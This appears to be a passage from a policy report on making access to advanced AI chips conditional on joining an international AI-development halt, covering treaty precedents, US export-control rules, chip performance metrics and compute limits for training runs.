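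Smugglers sold CFCs into the United States and Europe throughout the 1990s. In 2019 scientists traced a rise in emissions of a banned CFC to eastern China, years after China had reported ending production. Because China was a member of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty's ban on trade with non-members did nothing to deter the breach.

### Chemical weapons: bans in three stages

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and came into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 members. It now has 193. It sorts controlled chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and its trade rules are strictest for the chemicals with the fewest ordinary uses.

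Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers nerve agents, mustard gas and other chemicals with almost no commercial use. Since 1997 members have been allowed to transfer them only to other members, for purposes such as medical research. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some industrial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Members could sell these to non-members until April 2000 if the buyer's government certified the end use, but such sales are now banned. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in very large quantities, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. Non-members can still buy these with an end-use certificate. The convention required members to consider tighter rules after five years, but they never agreed on a ban.

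The three-year delay gave undecided governments a deadline. American chemical makers lobbied for ratification partly because they expected the trade rules to cost them as much as $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. The Senate approved the convention five days before it came into force.

The threat of lost trade has had little influence on states' decisions about the Chemical Weapons Convention when their security was at stake. Egypt has refused to join while Israel stays outside the nuclear treaty, and Israel has signed the convention but not ratified it. North Korea has neither signed nor ratified it. Syria joined in 2013, when the United States was threatening air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. Inspectors later concluded that Syrian forces had used chlorine and sarin again after joining, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights.

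The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules are an awkward precedent for AI chips. Judged by their effect on ordinary business, AI chips belong in Schedule 3, but the draft agreements to halt AI development would treat them almost like Schedule 1 chemicals.

### COCOM: an embargo with no offer

In 1949 the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM), which eventually had 17 members, including Japan and Australia. COCOM kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and advanced industrial technology that members would not sell to the Soviet Union, its allies or China. It operated without a treaty, and any member could block another's request for an exception.

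COCOM was meant to slow its targets' military progress. Those countries could not earn supply by accepting inspections or limiting their weapons, so COCOM's history shows nothing about whether such an offer would attract members, but it shows more about how suppliers behave. Britain dropped the extra restrictions on trade with China in 1957 despite American objections, and in the 1980s members relaxed the rules for China because it had become useful against Moscow. In the best-known breach, two companies from member states, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The sales took place in the early 1980s and became public in 1987.

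COCOM closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, admitted Russia and gave members no veto over one another's sales.

O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could at first resemble a modern COCOM, as today's chip export controls already do. Belfield argues that tying supply to inspected safety standards would be less hostile to China than those controls, because China would have a way to regain access. That argument holds only if China believes it would get chips by complying, and the way suppliers have treated India suggests that they often care more about who the buyer is than about what it has agreed to.

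### How AI chips differ from enriched uranium

O'Keefe calls the range of harmless uses the most glaring difference between AI chips and highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors run on fuel enriched to less than 5%, while weapons generally need about 90%, so a supplier can sell reactor fuel that will not work in a bomb without much more enrichment. AI chips have no equivalent of reactor-grade fuel. The chips that run a hospital's model could also train a new one, so inspectors have to watch how owners use them. Because the chips have many civilian uses, refusing supply would also affect patients and businesses, as well as the government that stayed out of the halt.

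Belfield notes that each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Fewer governments would therefore have to agree to restrict supply, and a rival would find it harder to step in. But each supplier state would also have more power to wreck the arrangement, because no other country could make up for its refusal to take part. This concentration may not last. Argentina, Brazil, China and South Korea all emerged as nuclear suppliers during the 1980s, and the older exporters then had to persuade them to adopt the same rules.

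Controls on AI chips could also be narrower than nuclear controls, which have to cover some machine tools and materials that ordinary factories use. Belfield and colleagues have estimated that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Belfield also argues that AI chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon makes the last one uncompetitive. Buyers who want to stay at the frontier must keep buying, which gives suppliers continuing leverage. This is a strong argument for Belfield's own proposal, under which frontier development would continue. It is much weaker for a halt, because banning research into better chips and stopping members from training larger models would make old chips lose their value more slowly. Ten thousand old chips could break the training limit in little more than a day, whether or not newer chips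 existed. A reactor that runs on imported fuel eventually stops without it, but a chip can keep running with only electricity, cooling and occasional repairs.

Uranium and plutonium are also easier to inspect than chips, because they give off radiation, which a chip in a warehouse does not, and inspectors can weigh and sample them. Even so, the IAEA, founded in 1957, did not have its standard agreement for inspecting all of a member's nuclear material until the early 1970s.

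A halt regime would also have to work better than the nuclear one. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft credit the nuclear treaty with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but point out that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea got the bomb anyway. The world has so far survived those four failures, but the draft's premise is that a single state that built superintelligence could be as dangerous as a nuclear war.

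## Turning today's export controls into a membership condition

The United States already decides country by country who may buy advanced AI chips, and it claims that authority over chips made abroad too. A supply condition could use the same system, with a list of countries that have joined the halt replacing the list of countries that Washington distrusts.

### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls. Suppose a dealer wants to send a thousand Nvidia H100s to a company in Saudi Arabia. The dealer looks up the chip on the Commerce Control List, where AI chips have the number 3A090 and servers containing them have 4A090. The bureau's regulations use lettered country groups to specify which destinations need a licence. Group D:5 consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia. Groups D:1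 and D:4 consist of countries that raise concerns about national security and missile technology, respectively. Saudi Arabia is in D:4, so the dealer must apply for a licence.

The bureau publishes its policy for each kind of licence application, which may be to presume approval, presume denial, or decide case by case. It can attach conditions to a licence, such as a duty to report who uses the chips. It can also write a licence exception, which lets certain shipments go ahead without an application.

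A sale can need a licence because of its buyer or purpose, even where the destination country does not trigger the requirement. Sellers need a licence to supply companies on the bureau's Entity List, and other rules cover purposes such as building a Chinese supercomputer. Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country, wherever the company operates. The bureau reaffirmed this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*.

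The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control AI chips that never enter the country, including many that TSMC makes in Taiwan. It covers a foreign-made product if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a factory whose main equipment depends on them. Nearly every advanced chip factory has such equipment. The version for AI chips applies to shipments to any country, and in December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the same method to some foreign-made chipmaking equipment.

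### From China to the whole world

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened those limits. The bureau also began to require licences for sales to countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China.

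In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which set terms for chip sales to every country. According to a White House fact sheet, buyers in 18 allied countries and territories faced no restrictions, and arms-embargoed countries remained shut out. All other countries formed a middle group, each with a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 needed no licence and did not count towards the cap. Companies that met security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 over two years.

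A government in the middle group could have doubled its cap to 100,000 by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the United States. This is the closest any government has come to a supply condition, since a state would have accepted obligations in return for more chips. But the diffusion rule was meant to keep the largest training runs in the United States and allied countries, so the countries with the most chips faced the fewest limits. A halt regime would put its heaviest duties on those countries. The rule's caps would also be far too loose for a halt. At the speed assumed earlier, 50,000 H100s linked by one owner would reach the draft agreements' 10^24 FLOP limit in under six hours.

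### Why the diffusion rule ended

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, after protests from industry and American partners. Exporters had not yet had to comply with most of it. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the objections but defends the idea of country tiers.

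India and Israel complained that they were not in the top group. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and much of Eastern Europe were also left out, although Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought these countries posed little risk of smuggling. The rule offered no route from the middle group to the top one, so it looked like a permanent exclusion of poorer countries. American cloud companies feared losing foreign customers. Some limits were also badly set. The allowance of 1,700 chips applied to each company each year, so a buyer could multiply it by setting up shell companies.

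A supply condition would provide the missing route to access, because any state could qualify by accepting published duties. But it would strengthen the commercial objection, because non-members would get no chips, whereas a country in the middle group could still buy tens of thousands under the diffusion rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also warned that drastic limits on allies could lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment, and that countries with no reliable source of advanced chips would have a strong reason to support Chinese chipmakers. Both risks would be greatest if the United States adopted the condition while China was still outside.

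The diffusion rule's failure is evidence about politics, but four months was too short a time to show whether governments would have signed arrangements to get more chips.

### Selling access to China and the Gulf

After May 2025 the Trump administration used chips as a bargaining tool in separate deals. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, an upgraded version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the licensing terms in January. It replaced the presumption of denial for sales to China with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the H200's level.

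The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from them. For each product, the total computing power sold to China may not exceed half of that sold to American customers. If Americans have bought a million H200s, for example, China can have at most 500,000. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment. The buyer must not be military, must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and must describe its physical security. A buyer that rents out the chips may not give model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without the bureau's approval.

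The clause about model weights is a useful precedent because it sets a condition on what happens to an AI model after the chip has left the country. But the exporter makes all these promises, relying on information from the buyer. The Chinese government promises nothing, and the rule doesn't limit how powerful a model anyone may train. According to Lawfare, Chris McGuire, an export-control analyst, argued that the safeguards would not stop China's AI industry from closing the gap or its military from using the chips, and that Washington should ban all AI chip sales to China. Anyone with that view would probably also oppose sending chips to China if it joined a halt.

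These sales also weaken what a halt regime could offer. A government that can buy H200s has less reason to accept inspections. However, China may get few in practice. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licences, though it still earned $2.4 billion from weaker chips in China last quarter.

The Biden administration spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati technology company, but failed to reach a wider agreement with the Emirati government. The Trump administration moved faster. In May 2025 Trump and the Emirati president announced a vast AI data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, and in November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.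 The Gulf deals show that governments with money and ambition will accept some supervision in return for chips. They are weaker evidence that such governments would give up building their own advanced models, which the deals did not require.

### Where the rules stand in December 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It restored licence requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and added five countries that the government associates with diversion. It also covers data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and tightens checks on chips that factories make for unapproved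 designers. Buyers in most other countries need no licence unless a parent company, a listing or a purpose triggers one. The public may comment until 19 January 2027.

Congress may soon put some of the controls into law. The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would speed up sales to allies by trusted American companies, according to FDD Action (2026). The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.

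On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that this was the last approval they needed, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. It had not passed this one by 5 December, and last year negotiators dropped a similar chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the final text. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that the House has passed a fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to cloud computing.

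None of these bills would offer chips in return for a limit on AI development. The AI OVERWATCH Act could hinder a halt, because if China joined during the 18-month ban, the president could not deliver the Blackwell-class chips that membership was supposed to bring. Congress could avoid this by adding a sentence that ends the ban for any state that joins a halt regime and passes its first inspections.

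### Replacing the country groups

The bureau's regulations already make membership a condition for some chemical exports. Section 742.18 implements the trade rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a supplement to part 745 lists the convention's members. If the destination for Schedule 2 chemicals is not on that list, the bureau's policy is to refuse a licence. A rule for AI chips could copy this structure, with a new supplement listing the members of the halt regime.

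The main clause would require a licence to send items under 3A090 or 4A090 to any foreign destination, with a presumption of approval for countries in the supplement and a presumption of denial for the rest. Most of the other changes would follow from this clause.

| Provision | In December 2026 | Under a supply condition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries needing a licence (section 742.6) | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, Macau and five others | Every foreign country |
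| Review policy | Denial presumed for D:5 countries, with case-by-case review of H200-class sales to China | Approval presumed for members, denial for non-members |
| Headquarters test | Buyers with a parent company in a D:5 country or Macau | Buyers with a parent company in a non-member |
| Exporter's certificate (part 748) | American supply, buyer's security, remote users, laboratory test | Declared facility, serial numbers, access for inspectors |
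| Controls on use (part 744) | Military use, supercomputers, large rentals to Chinese companies | The same, plus training above the halt limit in any country |
| Foreign direct product rule for AI chips | Worldwide | No change |

Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed defining an "allied country" as one that was in the bureau's Country Group A on 1 January 2026. A fixed date stops officials from quietly adding friendly countries, but it would shut out every state that joined a halt later. A statute for a halt should instead refer to the list of members as it stands on the day of the sale.

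The headquarters test has an odd result under the January 2026 rule. A Chinese company can get case-by-case review for H200s in Shanghai but faces a presumption of denial for the same chips in its data centre in Singapore. A halt regime would have a similar problem if a Brazilian bank wanted chips for its branch in Spain, and Spain had joined but Brazil had not. Refusing the sale would put more pressure on Brazil but do little for safety, because Spanish inspectors would watch the chips whoever owned them. Drafters should therefore apply the headquarters test only if they want that pressure.

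Exemptions for small orders would have to shrink. At the speed assumed earlier, the 1,700 chips that a company could buy without a licence under the diffusion rule could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a week. An exemption for non-members would need to be nearer the 16 H100-equivalents that owners could keep unmonitored under the halt drafts. It should also count purchases by related companies together.

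Drafters would also have to decide what happens to chips that buyers have ordered but not received. The November 2026 rule exempts only certain shipments already on their way, and only for 30 days. That is a better model for a halt than the Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption for existing contracts.

Worldwide licensing would greatly increase the bureau's workload. The bureau expected its January 2026 rule alone to add about 100 applications a year, and a rule covering every foreign buyer would add many more, mostly for sales it would approve anyway. It could write a licence exception for shipments to a member's declared facilities, provided that the seller gave notice and reported the serial numbers. Staff could then focus on unusual orders.

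### Who would decide that a state qualifies

Under the chemical rules, the bureau only has to record that a state has joined, which is a public fact, whereas deciding whether a state is complying with a halt requires judgement.

The Commerce Department could make this finding alone, as it does for today's country groups, but the finding could then become one more item in trade negotiations. In November 2025, during a trade truce with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended for a year a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. The bureau also does not always control its own rules. It announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November 2026 rule and directed its release. Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council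 on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before.

The United States could instead adopt the findings of the halt regime's own council. But the council that Scher and colleagues propose would let China veto a finding against itself. After such a veto, an American law that automatically followed the council would require the government to keep treating China as a member in good standing.

Splitting the decision would work better. American law could add a state to the list as soon as the regime's inspectors confirmed that its register matched its declared sites. The Commerce, State and Energy departments could suspend a state only for a breach named in the law, such as refusing an inspection, and the suspension would lapse after 90 days unless inspectors confirmed the breach or Congress extended it. Congress would get notice of each decision, as it would for chip licences under the AI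 OVERWATCH Act. A state considering a halt would want these limits, because without them it could give up its AI programme and then lose access to chips over an unrelated dispute with Washington.

### What the president could do without Congress

The bureau could write most of this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets it list controlled items, require licences for exports and for later transfers abroad, and take other steps needed to carry out the law. The act's stated purposes include furthering American foreign policy and fulfilling the country's declared international obligations, so a halt agreement would fit them well. Rules written under the act are also exempt from the usual notice and comment period, and the January 2026 rule took effect the day the bureau published it.

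Existing law can also cover chips already abroad, at least in principle. The November 2026 rule applies when a chip's holder changes its use, even if the holder had no part in the original sale. The bureau could treat a banned training run as such a change. Proving that the run had happened and getting a foreign owner to comply would be much harder.

The act covers exports but not sales inside the United States, so a halt would require Congress to pass a separate law restraining American developers. Other governments would be unlikely to accept a condition on supply from a country that had not bound its own companies. The act also covers goods, software and technology, but renting remote access to a chip is a service. The bureau currently handles this by controlling the chips that go into data centres.

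Export law can block a sale but cannot require a company to make one. The January 2026 rule puts American customers first, and memory makers have sold out. If American customers kept that priority under a halt regime, members promised chips might wait years for them. The promise would be more credible if the supplier states reserved a share of production for members, which would need legislation or contracts with the chipmakers.

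A later president could also withdraw the condition as easily as the Trump administration dropped the diffusion rule. A state would give up years of AI development in return for a regulation that could be quickly rescinded. The president could introduce the condition alone, but only an act of Congress or a ratified treaty would make the offer reliable.

### Conditions on states, buyers or chips

The diffusion rule put conditions on both states and buyers. Its trusted-company status let a well-run data centre in the middle group of countries buy far more chips than its country's cap allowed. Conditions on buyers are more precise, since they do not penalise a careful hospital group for its government's choices. But they would weaken a halt, because a country's largest companies could get chips without their government joining and would have no reason to lobby it to join. A buyer also cannot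 promise that no secret cluster exists elsewhere in the country, because only the state can let inspectors look for one.

A condition can also apply to the chip. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed cutting the diffusion rule's licence-free allowance from 1,700 H100-equivalents a year to 200 for companies in countries with a higher risk of diversion. They could still buy up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. Sixty days after the rule's publication, chips would qualify if the bureau could regularly check that they were still in a permitted country. After ten months, they would also qualify if they slowed down sharply in banned uses such as large-scale training. Either feature would have to resist tampering. Manufacturers would carry the burden of proof, which suits a bureau that Burga describes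 as chronically short of money and staff.

This approach would give chipmakers a commercial reason to build the tools a halt regime needs. But Burga does not recommend it for China or Russia, because a determined government with physical possession of the chips might defeat the protections. The same worry applies to any non-member that wants to keep training large models.

Under a halt, only member states should be able to buy chips in quantity, and which facilities receive them should depend on the buyer's record. The amount of supervision each facility needs could then depend on the features of its chips. Limited sales to hospitals in non-member states might also be possible if manufacturers can make chips that run existing models well but cannot train new ones. Those sales should stay very small until someone has tested whether a hostile owner could get around the restriction.

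## Choosing which chips and memory to cover

A supply condition has to define the chips it reserves for members. A definition that is too narrow would let non-members buy chips that fall just outside it, while one that is too broad would also restrict gaming computers. The United States has rewritten its definition several times since 2022, partly because Nvidia kept designing chips to fall outside it.

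### How American rules measure a chip

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations (multiplying two numbers and adding a third) a chip can do per second at its peak. The formula doubles it to count the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers do on their datasheets. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. Chips usually work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length gives similar scores for both. If the scores differ, the highest counts.

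The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

A chip's performance density is its TPP divided by the area of its dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits. The area includes only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in chips of about 16 nanometres and finer. Without a density limit, a maker could replace one powerful chip with several small ones, each under the TPP limit, for the buyer to link together. A 200-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 1,700 has a density of 8.5, which is high enough to keep it under export control.

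The table applies both formulas to Nvidia's published speeds and approximate die areas. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | 3.35 |
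| H20 (2024) | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 8.0 |

A chip falls into the stricter of two control classes if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. The A100, H100 and B200 all qualify. The looser class covers chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. The H20 is in neither class. It misses the looser class's first test by 32 points of TPP and its second by 0.3 of density.

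### How makers fit chips under a line

The first version of the rule, in October 2022, covered chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100, with links of 600 gigabytes a second, met both tests. Nvidia cut the links to 400, left the chip's processing power unchanged and sold the result in China as the A800. It did the same with the H100, whose links ran at 900, to make the H800.

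Slower links make it harder to combine chips for training, but engineers can work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of 3 × 10^24 FLOP for the run, which is three times what their draft would allow anyone.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test for link speed and adopted the present test, which combines TPP and density and caught both the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then made the H20, which had a die as large as the H100's but less than a sixth of the H100's computing performance. This lowered both its TPP and its density. The H20 also had faster memory than the H100. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and extended the requirement to any chip with similar memory or link speeds. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

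The January 2026 rule on sales to China added a limit on memory speed. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and it exchanges data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X falls just under the first limit, with a TPP of 20,800, according to *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl. The Bureau of Industry and Security also made it harder than before to design a chip to fit the limits, by accepting only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared and requiring exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. A halt regime could copy the cut-off date, so that new designs would stay controlled until inspectors had assessed them.

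Chip factories also need a test they can apply themselves, because a designer may lie about what a chip can do. Since 2025 the American rules have required factories to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or finer is a controlled data-centre chip. A factory can rebut this presumption with figures from an approved designer, or by confirming that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which it can estimate from the die area. An H100 has 80 billion. For chips without HBM, the ceiling rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based.

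### Why memory needs its own rule

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip must read nearly all of the model's weights from memory, but it does only about two operations with each weight. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each. An H100 can read them 48 times a second, so it can write at most 48 tokens a second for a single user, although its arithmetic units could handle thousands. The H20 has faster memory and could write up to 57. Serving many users together makes better use of the arithmetic units, because one pass through the weights can produce a token for each user. But the chip must also read a stored record of each user's conversation, so memory often remains the bottleneck.

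Training processes thousands of tokens together, so the chip does much more arithmetic each time it reads the weights, and arithmetic speed is usually the limit. A forum post, *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, describes the H200 as six times more powerful than the H20, which is about right for TPP. But the H200 has only 1.2 times the H20's memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models.

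Training still benefits from fast memory. Higher bandwidth lets developers train larger models and use their chips more efficiently, according to *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, an analysis by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and developers adjust it towards the ones that score well. The benefit is especially large there because generating attempts is the same work as running the model.

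A chip like the H20 would suit a halt regime better than it suited American policy towards China. Hospitals and banks could run existing models on it at nearly full speed, while a training run would need almost seven times as many H20s as H100s. Members might therefore prefer such chips for their own data centres. Scher and colleagues would also let inspectors cap the speed of links, arithmetic or memory in monitored facilities, to help tell permitted use from banned training. Selling such chips to non-members would be riskier, because a buyer could make up for weak chips by ordering more. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could speed up progress just by running.

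American rules control HBM separately when no processor comes with it. The control, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added with a compliance date of 31 December 2024, uses a third formula:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes a second ÷ area in square millimetres

Memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre needs a licence for export to China and other arms-embargoed countries. A stack of HBM3, the type in the H100, delivers 819 gigabytes a second from about 120 square millimetres, or roughly 7 per square millimetre. A typical graphics-memory chip delivers 64 gigabytes a second from 168 square millimetres, or about 0.4 per square millimetre. This wide gap makes the threshold hard to evade with small design changes.

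The HBM control exists because a country that can make processors may still lack the memory to go with them, as China largely does. It does not apply to HBM packaged with a processor, which the limits on processors are supposed to cover. But the H20 fell below those limits, so in early 2025 Nvidia could ship 96 gigabytes of HBM to China inside each H20, while memory makers needed a licence to send the same stacks separately.

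The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves a similar gap. It would monitor HBM factories, but it presumes denial only for sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members. An HBM stack sold on its own does no AI computation, so it would probably count as an ordinary advanced chip, which members may sell to non-members with authorisation. Drafters should add HBM to the goods that carry a presumption of denial.

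### Limits on clusters and training runs

Any limit on individual chips gives makers a reason to design a chip just below it. Scher and colleagues avoid much of this problem by limiting the total TPP in one place. Their draft defines an H100-equivalent as a TPP of 15,824, so the limit of 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring is a TPP of 253,184, whatever the mix of chips. It also limits the memory attached to those chips to 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s.

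The memory cap closes the H20 loophole. The limit on arithmetic alone would let an owner keep 106 H20s, but the memory cap lowers that to 13. The cap also hinders training spread over several small sites. When the links between sites are slow, each site usually keeps a full copy of the model, so the memory at each site limits the size of the model.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work together over any network. Internet connections outside data centres are slower than 25 gigabits a second. Three servers with eight H100s each in one building would be over the limit.

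The FLOP limits apply to training runs, and a simple formula shows how long a cluster would take to reach them:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Chips run below their peak speed in practice because they spend time waiting for memory and for one another. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve. An H100's peak is about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilisation, 16 of them do 16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 a second. At that rate, 10^24 operations take about 1.56 × 10^8 seconds, or five years.

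Scher and colleagues get two years because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the speed. The draft counts low-precision operations in full, so a developer could not halve the official size of a run by switching to 8-bit numbers.

| Total FLOP | Rule in the draft | 16 H100s, slower assumption | 16 H100s, faster assumption | 100 H100s, slower assumption | 100 H100s, faster assumption |
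|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Training above this needs approval | 18 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models above this | 6 months | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 12 days |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training above this | 5 years | 2 years | 10 months | 4 months |

DeepSeek's run took longer than even the slower assumption predicts. At 40% utilisation, the formula gives 42 days for 2,048 H800s to perform 3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days, so its utilisation by this measure was nearer 30%. A regulator should still use the faster assumption, because skilled cheats would try to get the most from their chips.

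The 10^23 FLOP limit covers further training of models that exist when the agreement takes effect. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of some of them. The draft would ban heavy modification of these models but not their use. This ban would be easier to break in secret than the one at 10^24 FLOP, because 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10^23 in ten weeks but would need two years to reach 10^24.

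American rules allow much larger quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts data centres that supply Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster, that means a TPP above 12 million. About 758 H100s would reach that threshold, 47 times the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters. On the slower assumption, they could perform 10^24 FLOP in 38 days.

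### What a different line would cost ordinary users

A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s, according to MIRI. Anyone above that limit would still own their chips, but might have to move them to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. This would matter most to hospitals that want to keep patient records on site.

Scher and colleagues think that the limit might have to fall to eight. This would double all the times for unmonitored clusters in the table, but any laboratory with more than one standard eight-chip server would need monitoring. The lower limit would also cover smaller groups of consumer chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of about 5,285, a third of an H100's, so 48 of them exceed the current limit and 24 would exceed the lower one. The draft's definition of AI chips can cover repurposed hardware, and it counts chips in the same place as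 a cluster. Read literally, the draft would require an animation studio or a large gaming café to register. Exempting separate desktop computers on an ordinary office network would solve this, though inspectors would have to watch for owners who rewired them.

A limit of 100 H100s, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, would exempt most universities, hospitals and small companies. But a cluster of that size could reach the banned level of training in four to ten months. The case for accepting that risk is that inspectors may miss many clusters this small anyway. However, under a lower limit, having an undeclared cluster of this size would itself be a violation, so inspectors who found one would not have to prove what its owner had trained.

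The American limits on individual chips spare consumers differently, by exempting chips with a TPP below 4,800 that makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The RTX 4090 exceeded that threshold, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. Ending the exemption and controlling every chip with a TPP above 1,600 and a high performance density would affect many gaming cards but do little to stop large training runs, since few developers would want to build a frontier model on thousands of them.

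### Moving the limits over time

American limits have loosened as hardware has improved. The 2022 rule set its limit at a TPP of 4,800, while the 2026 rule lets officials consider sales to China at more than four times that. A government trying to stay ahead of a rival can loosen its limits this way because it cares about the gap between the two countries' chips. A halt regime's limits have to reflect what a given amount of computing can produce, so they would have to fall as algorithms improved.

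If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the low end of current estimates, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 just over four years from now. After two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 H100s do now, and after three and a half years, a single RTX 4090 could. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

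If the limits kept falling, the regime would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. If the draft's restrictions on AI research worked, the limits could stay the same for years. To see whether progress was continuing, the regime's technical body would test models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If those models became more capable at the same size, the body would lower the limits.

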